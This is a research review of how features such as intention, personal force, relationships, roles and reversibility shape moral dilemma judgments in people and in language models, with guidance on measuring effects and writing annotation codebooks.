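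Christensen and colleagues apply a more detailed version of this idea. They ask what the character does, why, what kills the victim and what saves the others. In one dilemma, the character uses an injured person's body to break through burning debris, and the others escape through the gap. In another, the character pushes open a hatch to let oxygen into part of a sinking boat, which saves the others. The hatch falls on someone and kills them, but their death plays no part in the rescue.

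*Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) varied intention and directness separately. In the direct version of one dilemma, a driver about to hit a mother and child can swerve into an old woman. In the indirect version, the driver can swerve into a scaffold, which collapses on her. In the largest experiment, 300 people, mostly students in Germany, each read dilemmas with one of the four combinations of intention and directness and said whether they would act. The table shows how often they said yes when acting would prevent more harm than it caused.

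| | Harm is a side effect | Harm is a means |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect harm | 78% | 56% |
| Direct harm | 66% | 41% |

Using the harm as a means lowered support by 22 to 25 percentage points, and causing it directly lowered support by 12 to 15. The two effects showed no sign of interacting.

Other results conflict on this last point. In the Spanish study, directness mattered more when the death was a means. In an earlier experiment with 88 people, Ludwig and colleagues found that directness mattered only for side effects, but this pattern disappeared in the larger experiment. Bago and colleagues found strong evidence in Western countries that physical force matters more when the death is a means. Their evidence from Eastern countries was inconclusive, and the result for Southern countries depended on the story and on which participants they included. They had wanted 1,800 people per cluster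 after exclusions for this test, but for the trolley story they had only 323 in the Eastern cluster and 690 in the Southern cluster.

Intention and physical force each have a well-supported effect, but how they combine is still uncertain. Designers of dilemma sets should include all four combinations instead of assuming that one feature matters only when the other is present.

People might accept fewer harms used as a means for two reasons. They may be more reluctant to cause such a harm, or they may give less weight to the good it does. Ludwig and colleagues separated these using a method called process dissociation. They paired each dilemma with a version in which acting would do no good overall. In the driving example, swerving to avoid the mother and child would now hit a group of children. They then calculated two scores for each person:

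- U = share of actions rejected when they do no overall good − share rejected when they do
- D = share rejected when they do overall good ÷ (1 − U)

U estimates how strongly the person responds to outcomes. D estimates how often they refuse to cause harm when outcomes do not settle their answer, so its formula divides by 1 − U. Suppose someone rejects 75% of the harmful actions that do no overall good and 40% of those that do, the average rates in the largest experiment. Their U is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35, and their D is 0.40 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.62.

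When the harm was a means instead of a side effect, average D was higher (0.66 compared with 0.49) and average U was much lower (0.25 compared with 0.46). Ludwig and colleagues had expected only D to change. The result suggests that people become more reluctant to harm and less responsive to the benefits. A set of dilemmas in which every harm is a means could therefore make people seem to care less about outcomes than they usually do.

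Both kinds of harm differ from accidents. Christensen and colleagues call their side effects "accidental", but the character can usually foresee the death. For half of the students, the final question explained how the action would kill the victim whenever the death was a side effect. This made no significant difference to the ratings.

Awad and colleagues cite research showing that most people judge accidental wrongs less harshly than intentional ones, though the difference varies across cultures and disappears in some small-scale societies. That research compares intentional wrongs with accidental ones, so it does not show how people distinguish harm used as a means from harm foreseen as a side effect. A character who has yet to choose can only risk an accident, and the uncertainty feature already covers risk.

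Malice is a separate case because a malicious person wants the harm for its own sake. Suppose the ranger has a grudge against the beekeeper and enjoys the thought of ruining him. Removing the hives would still protect the wild bees, and the beekeeper's loss would contribute nothing to that goal, so "side effect" would be the correct label. But many readers would probably judge the ranger more harshly. A stray sentence about a character's motives could therefore change the answer without changing any of the eight features.

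### Relationship to the victim

Trolley problems usually involve strangers, while most everyday moral judgments concern people who know each other. *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) examines what people expect from different relationships and whether those expectations explain what they consider wrong.

In the first study, 423 Americans rated how much each of 20 relationships should involve care, reciprocity (treating each other as equals and returning favors), hierarchy and sex. Scores near 100 mean people strongly expect something, and scores near −100 mean they think it has no place in the relationship. The relationship between a boss and an employee scored 85 for hierarchy, 29 for reciprocity and 8 for care. The one between housemates scored 87 for reciprocity, 25 for care and −4 for hierarchy, and the one between romantic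 partners scored 92 for care and 85 for reciprocity.

In the second study, 1,320 other people each considered one of ten relationships and rated how wrong 12 fairly ordinary acts would be, such as seeing the other person cry and walking away, or refusing a reasonable order. A statistical model based on the first group's expectations explained 69% of the variation in these ratings between relationships. Models based on social closeness, genetic relatedness or how much the two people affect each other's lives each explained 44%, and none of these three measures was a significant predictor.

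This is a problem for any scale that ranks relationships only by closeness, from strangers to friends to relatives. Judging by what people expect, walking away from someone in tears should be worse for a romantic partner than for a boss, but refusing an order should be worse for an employee than for a housemate. How serious a wrong is depends on which expectation it violates, and a closer relationship does not always make it worse, so "friend" or "colleague" is a more useful label than "close" or "distant".

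Reciprocity did not fit the pattern as well as the other expectations. Earp and colleagues suggest that they may have combined two different things, the way strangers keep track of who owes what and the way friends and relatives help each other according to need. All their participants were in the United States. The researchers cite earlier work in which people in Mysore, India, expected care from a wider range of people, including strangers, than people in New Haven did.

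These ratings are about small wrongs with no offsetting benefit, so they do not show how relationships affect a choice between two harms. Christensen and colleagues cite *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* as evidence that closeness to the victim matters more in such choices than the number of people saved, but they consider the question unsettled.

A relationship can also favor either option in a dilemma. If the loan applicant were the clerk's brother, reporting him would hurt someone she loves. If the applicant were instead borrowing her brother's money, the relationship would give her a reason to report the applicant. A label that records only "relative" would not distinguish the two cases.

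### Role obligations

If the applicant is her brother, the clerk also has a conflict between her family and her job. Her duty to the bank comes from her position and would be the same whoever applied. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* describes a similar distinction in Confucian culture, where a person's moral duties depend on both closeness and status.

*A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility* (Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar, 2018) defines a social role as a position in an institution such as a company, a family or a sports team. The role determines what a person may or must do, whom they have authority over, and how others expect them to behave. People with authority often have more influence on what happens, so the researchers designed an experiment to separate a person's role from their part in causing harm.

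Each of 209 online participants read about a company that saves money by installing a cheaper part. For some participants the part raised the company's emissions, and for others it lowered them. A manager and a technician discuss the part, and both say they do not care about the environment. The manager makes the decision in some versions and leaves it to the technician in others. When emissions rose, participants blamed the manager more than the technician, even when the technician had decided and they thought the two had caused the harm about equally. When emissions fell, participants praised the technician more.

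People may have blamed the manager for not stepping in, since the manager could presumably have overruled the technician. Because that power is part of the manager's role, this is more an account of how roles work than an alternative explanation. A bigger limitation is that participants assigned blame for something that had already happened and did not say what the manager ought to do next, which is the kind of judgment a dilemma calls for.

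Roles and closeness are easy to confuse because they often go together. Earp and colleagues point out that people would blame a mother for not feeding her hungry child but would not normally blame a restaurant owner for not feeding someone who can't pay. The mother both loves the child and is responsible for feeding it, so this comparison cannot show which matters more. A better comparison would be between a babysitter who met the child an hour ago and a visiting aunt, because the babysitter is responsible for feeding the child but the aunt is the one who is close to it.

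Haidt and Baron's experiments compared friends with strangers and superiors with equals. The relationship between the two people affected how wrong the behavior seemed to participants and how much they cared about the difference between acting and failing to act. That difference was larger when the person being judged had little responsibility for the other. When the person had more responsibility, participants seemed to pay more attention to the outcome and less to how it came about. If a child eats poisonous berries, a babysitter who watched and said nothing may seem almost as bad as one who handed them over. For a stranger on a nearby bench, the gap would probably be much wider.

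## How language models respond when a feature changes

People judge a dilemma differently when its features change, but researchers now use dilemma sets mainly to study language models. If a model's answers never depended on the number of victims, a set could keep that number fixed without distorting the results. Several research teams have varied particular features and measured how much models' answers change.

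### Measuring the effect of a feature

The usual measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which political scientists developed for surveys that vary several features at once. It is the average change in the chance of a given answer when one feature moves from one level to another. If every dilemma has two versions that differ only in that feature, the formula is:

- AMCE = average chance of the answer at the new level − average chance at the old level

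Suppose a researcher rewrites three dilemmas so that enforcing a rule would hurt forty people instead of one. The chance that a model enforces the rule falls from 80% to 50% in the first dilemma and from 60% to 45% in the second, but stays at 90% in the third. The average falls from 76.7% to 61.7%, so the AMCE is −15 percentage points.

Because the AMCE is an average, it would be zero if a feature raised the chance by 20 points in one dilemma and lowered it by 20 in another, even though the feature mattered in both. The result also depends on the other features in the set, as Christensen and colleagues found for intention.

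### Small edits to short dilemmas

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer started from an existing collection of short dilemmas called MoralChoice. They used 302 in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill", and the other does not. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three new versions of each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed them:

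- The consequentialist edit (269 dilemmas) spells out a benefit of breaking the rule. Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- The emotional edit (138 dilemmas) describes the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, such as the hostages' terrified screams.
- The relational edit (178 dilemmas) makes the person who benefits someone close. The hostages become "your family".

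Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, ten times for each combination of three ways of asking and two orders of the options. Most models usually kept the rule before the edits, and nearly all became more likely to break it afterward, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict before the edits shifted about as much as the others. Averaged over all the models, the consequentialist edit had the largest effect and the relational edit had the smallest.

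Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people, mostly young Europeans, about 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma. The table compares the average shifts toward breaking the rule, in percentage points, with the shifts for two models on the larger set of dilemmas. "With reasoning" means the model worked through the problem before answering.

| | Consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
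|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | 6.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 11.6 | 6.3 | 5.1 |

People's answers shifted most when the edit involved someone close, while most models' answers shifted most when it spelled out the consequences. One possible reason is that survey participants were told to go with their gut feeling, which may favor loyalty over calculation. The order among people is uncertain, however, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 4 to 13 points for the consequentialist edit and 5 to 19 for the relational one.

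A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the edits as people did. To measure agreement, the researchers treated the survey participants as a single respondent, a method from *MoCa* (Nie and colleagues, 2023), and sorted each answer into "break the rule", "keep the rule" or "ambiguous". GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often, on 65% of the dilemmas. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only 35%, but its shifts after the emotional edits had the highest rank correlation with people's shifts, at 0.61 (1 is a perfect match).

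This is possible because agreement depends on the answers to the original dilemma, while the AMCE depends on how much the answers change when the feature changes. Suppose 45% of people would break a rule for a stranger and 65% would break it for a sister. A model that breaks the rule 45% of the time in both cases matches people on the original dilemma but misses the effect of the relationship. A model that goes from 15% to 35% disagrees with people on the original dilemma but reproduces the 20-point effect.

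Training can also change how closely a model's shifts match people's without much changing how often it agrees with them on the original dilemmas. OpenHermes and two other models in the study are built on Mistral 7B but received different further training. All three agreed with people on 35% to 40% of the original dilemmas. After the consequentialist edits, the correlations between their shifts and people's were 0.52, 0.54 and 0.17.

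Twenty dilemmas are too few to say much about any one model. With a sample that small, a correlation needs to be about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only 6 of the 66 in the study are that high. The safer conclusion, about models in general, is that testing them on unedited dilemmas does not show how they will respond when a feature changes.

It is also unclear exactly which features the edits changed. Sauter and Schirmer wanted to make the benefits explicit without changing the outcomes, but preventing "further crimes" arguably adds a new benefit. The consequentialist edit may therefore have raised the stakes, the number of people helped, or both. Since every edit gave a reason to break the rule, the study cannot show whether reasons to follow it would shift models' responses as much.

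The study had no control edits, so some of the change in answers could also come from simply adding text. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva used edits that could serve as controls, such as removing an unimportant sentence or changing the weather. If trivial edits moved answers by 5 points, a 6-point effect from a relationship would be very weak evidence that the relationship itself mattered.

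*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares answers to 100 dilemmas with and without a description of the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer both times in 84 of them. The description may have caused the other 16 answers to change, though a model can also answer differently when given the same text twice.

### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

A feature's effect can depend on what the researcher asks. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* gives six models scenarios in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The scenarios vary the severity of the crime and the culprit's closeness to the witness, with four levels of each. Fraud, for example, ranges from a $20 lie on an expense claim to a $20,000 one. Each of the 16 combinations appears in 27 prompts with different crimes and wordings.

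Every prompt ends with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether the model itself would. This gives 1,296 prompts (16 × 27 × 3). For all three questions, models generally favored reporting more as the crime became more serious and less as the culprit became closer.

These effects varied greatly in size between the questions. On average, models answered more than 90% of the time that reporting was right, and about as often that they would do it themselves. But they predicted that people would report only about half the time, and this prediction depended much more on who the culprit was. When the culprit was a best friend burgling a home, o3-mini answered that reporting was right because of property rights and justice, but predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty.

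Dilemma sets usually ask what someone should do. When a model already favors reporting in nearly every case, a change in severity or closeness can raise that rate only slightly. A researcher who asked only what is right might conclude that friendship has little effect on the model, even though it changes the model's predictions about people.

The study does not establish whether those predictions are accurate. Four members of the research team judged 80 of the scenarios as a check, but they decided whether each crime should be reported, which doesn't show what witnesses actually do. The gap between the two questions also does not hold for every model. One version of the open model OLMo predicted that people would report the crime 75% of the time but judged reporting to be right only 58% of the time.

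The severity levels differ in more than the size of the loss. In the mildest burglary, the culprit walks through an open door to take small goods, and in the most serious one, he cuts through a security gate. A model could be reacting to the value of the goods or to the force used to get in.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found another split between judging and deciding, in which a feature affected how models judged a person but had almost no effect on their decisions. They described two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had a history of heavy drinking or another harmful habit. Models rated that patient's responsibility for the habit at an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, and people rated it at 4.42. But most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while models tended to choose at random.

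### Separating a feature from its wording

Changing a feature always changes the wording too, and models can be very sensitive to wording. The invented example below shows how often a model recommends an expensive phone plan at two prices and in two phrasings of the same story.

| | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing A | 90% | 40% |
| Phrasing B | 60% | 10% |

The higher price lowers the rate by 50 points in both phrasings. But a researcher who wrote the low-price version in phrasing A and the high-price version in phrasing B would measure a drop of 80 points. If the phrasings were swapped, the drop would be only 20 points. Testing every phrasing at every price avoids this error.

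Libert and colleagues used this design with nine models. The models acted as AI agents, meaning that they could take actions through software tools, in three scenarios:

- In the chemical spill, the agent can stop a leak without waiting for approval. The possible harm grows from a contained leak to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school.
- In the sales scenario, the agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. The extra cost grows from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension.
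- In the privacy scenario, the agent can tell a user how a financial service handles data or just link to the policy. The data grows more sensitive, from a name and email address to medical records.

Each model answered all 25 versions of each scenario (five paraphrases at each of five levels) 100 times. Comparing paraphrases at the same level shows the effect of wording. Averaging the five paraphrases at each level and then comparing the levels shows the effect of the feature.

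To check whether the feature had a consistent effect, Libert and colleagues calculated monotonicity, the change from the first level to the last divided by the total movement between levels. If the rates at the five levels were 90%, 70%, 40%, 20% and 5%, the change and the total movement would both be 85 points, and the score would be 1. If the rates were 90%, 50%, 80%, 30% and 5%, the total movement would be 145 points, and the score would be 0.59. The actual formula also corrects for random variation, and a model whose rate never changes scores 1.

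Monotonicity was at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, so answers rarely moved back and forth as a feature escalated. The effect of escalation varied greatly between scenarios, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, but disclosed the privacy information nearly every time, however sensitive the data was. Unlike Claude, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large barely responded to the price of the upgrade.

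Paraphrasing had the largest effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a gap of 99 points between paraphrases at the same level. The largest such gap was 46 points for Mistral Large and between 55 and 97 points for the other seven models. Most differences between paraphrases were smaller than these maximums.

The 5- to 15-point shifts in Sauter and Schirmer's study are averages over a hundred or more dilemmas. Averaging should cancel out much of the effect of wording, provided that this effect varies randomly from one dilemma to the next. The average shift can therefore be informative even when the shift in a single dilemma, tested in one phrasing, is not. But if GPT-4o wrote all the edits in a similar style, averaging would not remove the effect of that style.

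The experiment has only three scenarios, so it cannot show how often models respond to stakes in general. The spill also combines two features, because poisoning a school harms more people and harms them more seriously.

### Which features researchers have tested

The table summarizes the evidence for each of the eight features. Most of these studies predate the latest models, so the results may not hold for them.

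| Feature | Tests on language models |
|---|---|
| Stakes | Direct tests, though other features often change too |
| Reversibility | No direct test known |
| Number affected | Tests in life-and-death dilemmas |
| Uncertainty | No direct test of the probability of harm known |
| Relationship to the victim | Tests with a close beneficiary or a close culprit |
| Role obligations | Tests in which the duty changes along with the role |
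| Personal agency | Direct tests |
| Intention | Tests in life-and-death dilemmas |

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on personal agency. It uses two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one version of a dilemma about a badly injured deer, a friend will put the deer down only if asked. In the other, the friend will do it unless stopped. If a model's choices depend only on the outcome, it should act in one version and do nothing in the other. Doing nothing in both suggests a preference for inaction.

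Across eight models, the share of dilemmas in which the model chose inaction in both versions ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which AI personas representing five ethical theories disagreed. Models averaged 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite tendency, acting in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas. The two tendencies cancel out in an AMCE because, when the default switches from sparing the deer to killing it, the change in how often the deer dies equals the share of "inaction in both" minus the share of "action in both". Across all the dilemmas, this difference is 54 points for Gemma and −16 for Gemini. A model with 20% of each would have an AMCE of zero, despite answering inconsistently in 40% of the dilemmas.

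Numbers and agency often appear together in the same dilemma. *CORDA* (2026) reports that nine of ten models behaved as if avoiding direct harm mattered more than reducing total harm. For example, they would let five patients die rather than kill one healthy patient. This result doesn't show how their answers would change with 50 patients. The image-based dilemmas by Yang and colleagues are better suited to that question because they vary numbers and physical force separately. They also control intention, which *OffTheRails* (2024) tested on GPT-4 and Claude 2 with written dilemmas.

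*RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of role obligations. It draws pairs from 65 roles, such as grandparent and police officer, and gives each role in a pair a duty at three levels of urgency. The nine combinations of urgency for each of 1,546 pairs make 13,914 stories. Ten models chose which role should come first. They chose a role slightly more often when its duty was more urgent, but mostly favored the same roles regardless of urgency. GPT-4.1 tended to put safety jobs, such as air traffic controller and lifeguard, first.

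Shin and colleagues scored the models from 0, for always following urgency, to 225, for always doing the opposite. All ten models scored between 72 and 86, worse than the 50 that random choices would score. A model can score worse than random even if it chooses the more urgent duty more than half the time, because the score penalizes firm preferences heavily. For example, a model that always picks its preferred role, except in 40% of the cases where the other duty is more urgent, would choose the more urgent duty 70% of the time but score 61.

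The stories also give different roles different duties, so a model might favor an air traffic controller because of what is happening at the airport. To isolate the effect of the role, a researcher would have to keep the duty the same and change only who holds it. One result from Sauter and Schirmer suggests that this would be worth doing, since their edits changed people's responses a lot but hardly changed the models' responses when a dilemma contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger.

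The closest test of uncertainty is by Hosseini and colleagues, who varied whether the patient had known that the habit was risky, could easily have found out, or had no way of knowing. When the patient had no way of knowing, models reduced the responsibility they assigned to the patient more than people did. This result concerns blame for a past choice, so it does not show whether a model would be more willing to take an action with a 10% chance of harm than one with a 90% chance.

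Work on reversibility remains theoretical. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) ranks types of harm by how reversible they are and argues that most major ethical theories give irreversible harm more weight. Researchers already have methods for testing whether models also give it more weight. In the beekeeper dilemma, a researcher could keep the loss at three months' income and change only whether next year's harvest can make up for it. Testing both versions with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the loss, each in several phrasings, would measure the effects of reversibility and uncertainty together.

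## Writing a codebook for the features

A codebook is a written guide for deciding which level of each feature a dilemma has. It defines the features, lists their levels, and gives rules for cases in which two careful readers might disagree. A researcher who edits a dilemma to make a harm permanent already knows that feature's level in each version, but when a model has written thousands of dilemmas, someone has to read each one and decide.

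### What each label describes

Most dilemmas contain more than one harm, so the simplest codebook, which gives the whole dilemma one label per feature, can be ambiguous. Suppose the ranger can either remove one beekeeper's hives or leave them and let thirty fruit growers, who rely on the wild bees, lose part of their crop. An annotator could label the number affected as one or thirty, depending on which harm they have in mind.

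Labeling each option separately avoids this problem. An option's harms are those that would happen if the character chose it but not if the character chose the other option, including harms the character fails to prevent. Each option's harms are therefore harms that the other option avoids, so the labels cover benefits too. If the fruit growers' loss is only a possibility, the benefit of removing the hives is uncertain, while the harm to the beekeeper may be certain, and a single label could not record both.

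For some dilemmas, annotators need an even smaller unit, the affected person. If the ranger's sister would also lose her job when the hives are removed, no single relationship label fits both her and the beekeeper. Annotators could add a row for each affected person, and combine people who face the same loss and have the same relationship to the character into one row.

Labeling smaller units takes more work. With eight features and two options, each dilemma needs 16 labels, so a set of 12,000 dilemmas needs 192,000. A reasonable default is to label each option by its most serious harm and add a row only when another group suffers a harm about as serious.

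### Levels and decision rules

The table illustrates what a codebook might contain. Nobody has tested it. Every feature also has a "not stated" level.

| Feature | Levels | Rule for annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Minor; moderate; severe | Judge how bad the harm is while it lasts, for the person it hurts most. A setback lasting weeks or months is moderate. Losing life, health, freedom or a livelihood is severe. |
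| Reversibility | Reversible; partly reversible; irreversible | Choose "reversible" if the victims can be as well off as before within five years. |
| Number affected | 1; 2–10; 11–100; over 100 | Count the people who suffer the harm, not everyone who might be upset about it. |
| Uncertainty | Certain; likely; unlikely; unknown | Use only what the character knows. "Likely" starts at 50%. |
| Relationship to the victim | Stranger; colleague or acquaintance; friend; relative or partner | If several apply, choose the closest. |
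| Role obligations | Duty favors the option; duty opposes it; duties on both sides; no relevant duty | Count only duties that come with the position, whoever holds it. |
| Personal agency | Does the harm; brings it about indirectly; lets it happen | Ignore the tool. Shooting someone counts as doing the harm. |
| Intention | Means; side effect | Imagine that the victim escapes the harm. If the character's plan then fails, the harm is a means. |

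Some of these cutoffs are arbitrary. The five-year cutoff could as easily be three years, as long as every annotator uses the same number. More levels preserve more detail, but they also give annotators more to disagree about and divide the set of dilemmas into more cells.

Other rules reduce overlap between features. For example, annotators judge stakes by how bad the harm is while it lasts. Otherwise they might call every permanent harm severe, and the stakes label would duplicate the reversibility label. Some overlap is unavoidable because death is severe and irreversible on any definition.

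Annotators use "not stated" when two careful readers could fill a gap in the story differently. Without this level, they would have to guess, and they might mark every unnamed customer as a stranger. The set would then seem full of strangers even though most of its stories leave the relationship open. "Unknown" is used only for the uncertainty feature, when the story mentions a possible harm but nobody can tell how likely it is.

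Rules work better with examples, especially of cases that could mislead annotators. *A Data-Driven Approach To Understanding Your Morality*, a study by Over and Greenberg for the website Clearer Thinking, has separate instructions for each property it rates. For abuse of power, the scale runs from 0 to 10. A team leader who assigns tasks fairly scores 0, a supervisor who denies someone a promotion out of dislike scores 3, and a politician who steers contracts to relatives scores 7. Someone who poisons a neighbor's pet out of spite also scores 0, because the act is cruel but the person has no power over the neighbor. Examples like this discourage annotators from giving an act a high rating just because it seems very wrong.

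### Labeling one dilemma

In an invented dilemma, Lena supervises the laboratory at a small clinic. Her friend Tom, a technician, has mislabeled several samples this month. If she reports him, the clinic will suspend him without pay for two months. If she keeps quiet, a patient might get the wrong treatment and lose the sight in one eye.

| Feature | Report Tom | Keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Moderate | Severe |
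| Reversibility | Reversible | Irreversible |
| Number affected | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty | Certain | Unknown |
| Relationship to the victim | Friend | Not stated |
| Role obligations | Duty favors the option | Duty opposes it |
| Personal agency | Brings it about indirectly | Lets it happen |
| Intention | Side effect | Side effect |

An annotator would start by identifying the harm of each option. Tom loses pay if Lena reports him, and the patient loses their sight if she doesn't. Most of the labels then follow from the rules. The patient could be a stranger or someone Lena has known for years, so the annotator would label their relationship "not stated".

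Intention takes more thought. The harm to Tom is his lost pay, which is a side effect of reporting him because patients would be just as safe if the clinic paid him during his suspension. The suspension itself might look like a means, since it protects patients by keeping him out of the laboratory.

Reversibility is the hardest feature to label because the two options differ. An annotator limited to one label for the whole dilemma might choose "partly reversible", which would be wrong for both harms. Choosing the worse level, "irreversible", would make the dilemma look the same as one in which both harms are permanent. Labeling each option separately preserves the difference, and a researcher can simplify the labels later, for example by counting how many dilemmas have a permanent harm on only one side.

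Annotators could also confuse whether a harm is reversible with whether the choice is. Lena cannot take back a report, but Tom can recover from the suspension. If she keeps quiet, she can still report him next week, but a patient who has lost sight in one eye by then will not get it back. Labeling the choices instead of the harms would therefore swap the two labels. Both properties could affect people's answers, so a codebook has to specify which one to label, and the one above uses the reversibility of the harm.

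### MoCa's five factors

The closest published precedent for such a codebook comes from psychology experiments. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. In 144 of them, the question is whether someone caused an outcome. The other 62, from four papers, are moral stories in which someone could harm one person or group to help another. *MoCa* describes the moral stories using five factors, each with two levels. Four are the same as in the Spanish study: personal force, evitability, intention (here called "causal role") and benefit recipient ("beneficence"). The fifth, locus of intervention, is whether the character acts on the threat, such as a runaway train, or on the people it threatens, such as the workers on the track.

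Two annotators worked on the stories. The measure of their agreement was overlap, which is the number of items both marked divided by the number that either marked. If each marks nine factors and eight are the same, the overlap is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. Their overlap was 0.892 for the factors in the causal stories. In the moral stories, the original experimenters had already specified the factors, so the annotators only highlighted the passages that showed each one. Their overlap for those passages was 0.842.

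Agreement about passages is evidence that readers can see the factors in the text, but it doesn't show that two people reading an unfamiliar dilemma would choose the same levels. The experimenters knew the levels because they had designed the stories around them. When a model writes a new dilemma, nobody knows the levels in advance.

Nie and colleagues then compared people's answers with models' answers. Twenty-five people in the United States and the United Kingdom answered yes or no to each story. More than 60% said yes to 23 of the moral stories and fewer than 40% said yes to 10, which left 29 without a clear majority. When the researchers sorted answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", GPT-4 agreed with people more often than the other models did, but only 41.9% of the time.

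The AMCEs show which factors influenced the answers. The table gives the general tendency Nie and colleagues describe in people and what they found in models. These models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Factor | People tend to accept harm more when | Models in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | It is a side effect | No model clearly preferred side effects |
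| Personal force | The character is less directly involved | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched people |
| Evitability | It would have happened anyway | ChatGPT, Claude v1 and GPT-4 had the strongest preference of this kind |
| Beneficence | The character benefits too | ChatGPT and GPT-4 preferred actions that benefited only others, while Claude v1 leaned the other way |
| Locus of intervention | The character acts on the threat | GPT-4 seemed to agree, but the evidence was inconclusive |

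Models that gave similar overall answers could therefore weigh the same factor differently. Misreading does not seem to be the main reason the models disagreed with people. The researchers examined explanations for ten moral stories on which each of four models had disagreed with people. They found misstated facts in two cases from Claude v1, three from a smaller model, and none from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

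Nie and colleagues' AMCEs are less reliable than those from edited pairs. They averaged the answers to all the stories at one level of a factor and subtracted the average for all the stories at the other, so other differences between the stories could affect the result. They argue that factors are likely to be mixed fairly randomly across stories from different papers, but acknowledge that their selection may have biased the estimates.

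They also tried using GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) as an annotator. For each factor, they gave it a few handwritten examples and a passage that a person had already picked out, and it had to choose the level. The table compares its accuracy with that of always choosing the more common level.

| Factor | Baseline | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal force | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Beneficence | 54.2% | 77.5% |
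| Evitability | 54.2% | 72.1% |
| Causal role | 62.5% | 57.9% |
| Locus of intervention | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| All moral factors | 55.4% | 70.9% |

The model's overall accuracy was 70.9%, about 15 points above the baseline, but it did worse than the baseline on causal role. Newer models may do much better, but the contrast between factors is still a useful warning for anyone writing a codebook. A single sentence usually makes clear whether someone pushed a victim. A reader can tell a means from a side effect only by working out what would have happened if the victim had escaped, and the passage may not contain enough of the story for that.

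### Schemes that label different properties

Other researchers have used similar words for quite different properties. In 2025, Aijaz, Batra and colleagues, in *Moral Compass*, released the Moral Decision Dataset, which has 13,576 cases from 28 Reddit forums. A language model filled in the features of each case, several of which have fixed levels:

- Severity of the consequence: mild, moderate or significant.
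- Utility of the consequence: good, bad or neutral.
- Duration of the consequence: short-term or long-term.
- Moral intention: good, bad or no intention.
- Moral decision: right, wrong or grey.

The model also named the ethical principles that the action upheld or violated, in fewer than five words each.

Duration is the closest of these to reversibility, but a long-lasting harm can still be reversible. A false entry in a credit record might hurt someone for years, even though the bank could correct it in a day. "Intention" here means the person's motive, so the ranger with a grudge would have a bad intention even though the beekeeper's loss is a side effect.

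Aijaz and colleagues also calculate an overall ethics score for an action. In their trolley example, the consequences of sacrificing five people score −0.8 and those of sacrificing one score −0.2. Each victim suffers the same harm, so the scores differ because the number of victims differs, and this part of the score combines stakes with the number affected. Combining them may be reasonable for reaching a verdict, but a researcher couldn't use the combined score to check whether a set of dilemmas varies both.

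Several of the levels also require a moral judgment. An annotator who has to call a motive "good" or an action "wrong" may let their overall impression of the case influence the other labels. Terms such as "one person" or "lets it happen" avoid much of this problem because people who disagree about what the character should do can still agree on them. Eight ethicists checked 32 of the dataset's cases by rating how much they agreed with the model's output. Aijaz and colleagues describe the agreement as fairly good but accept that the sample may be too small to represent the whole dataset. The ethicists also rated the model's answers instead of labeling the cases themselves, which could have made agreement more likely.

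Over and Greenberg started with people's judgments instead of ethical theory. They listed 38 principles that might explain why someone considers an action wrong and wrote 323 scenarios. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 rated how strongly each principle applied to each scenario, and a person chose the rating when the two models differed more than slightly. Then 359 participants each rated the immorality of about 130 scenarios. The researchers used these ratings to calculate how much weight each participant gave each principle.

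They kept 15 principles, which they call dimensions: abuse of power, authority, Christianity, dishonesty, emotional pain, harm to the vulnerable, impurity, inequality, loyalty, prejudice, property rights, the social contract, social taboos, unfairness and utilitarianism. For the median participant, these explained 47% of the variation in judgments. Around eight dimensions were enough for most people, but which ones varied from person to person. Even dishonesty, the most widely shared dimension, had no weight for 14% of participants.

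Most of these dimensions are closer to values than to features. Dishonesty, for example, describes what is wrong with an action but not how many people it harms. The utilitarian dimension compares total harm with total benefit, so it combines several features that a codebook needs to separate.

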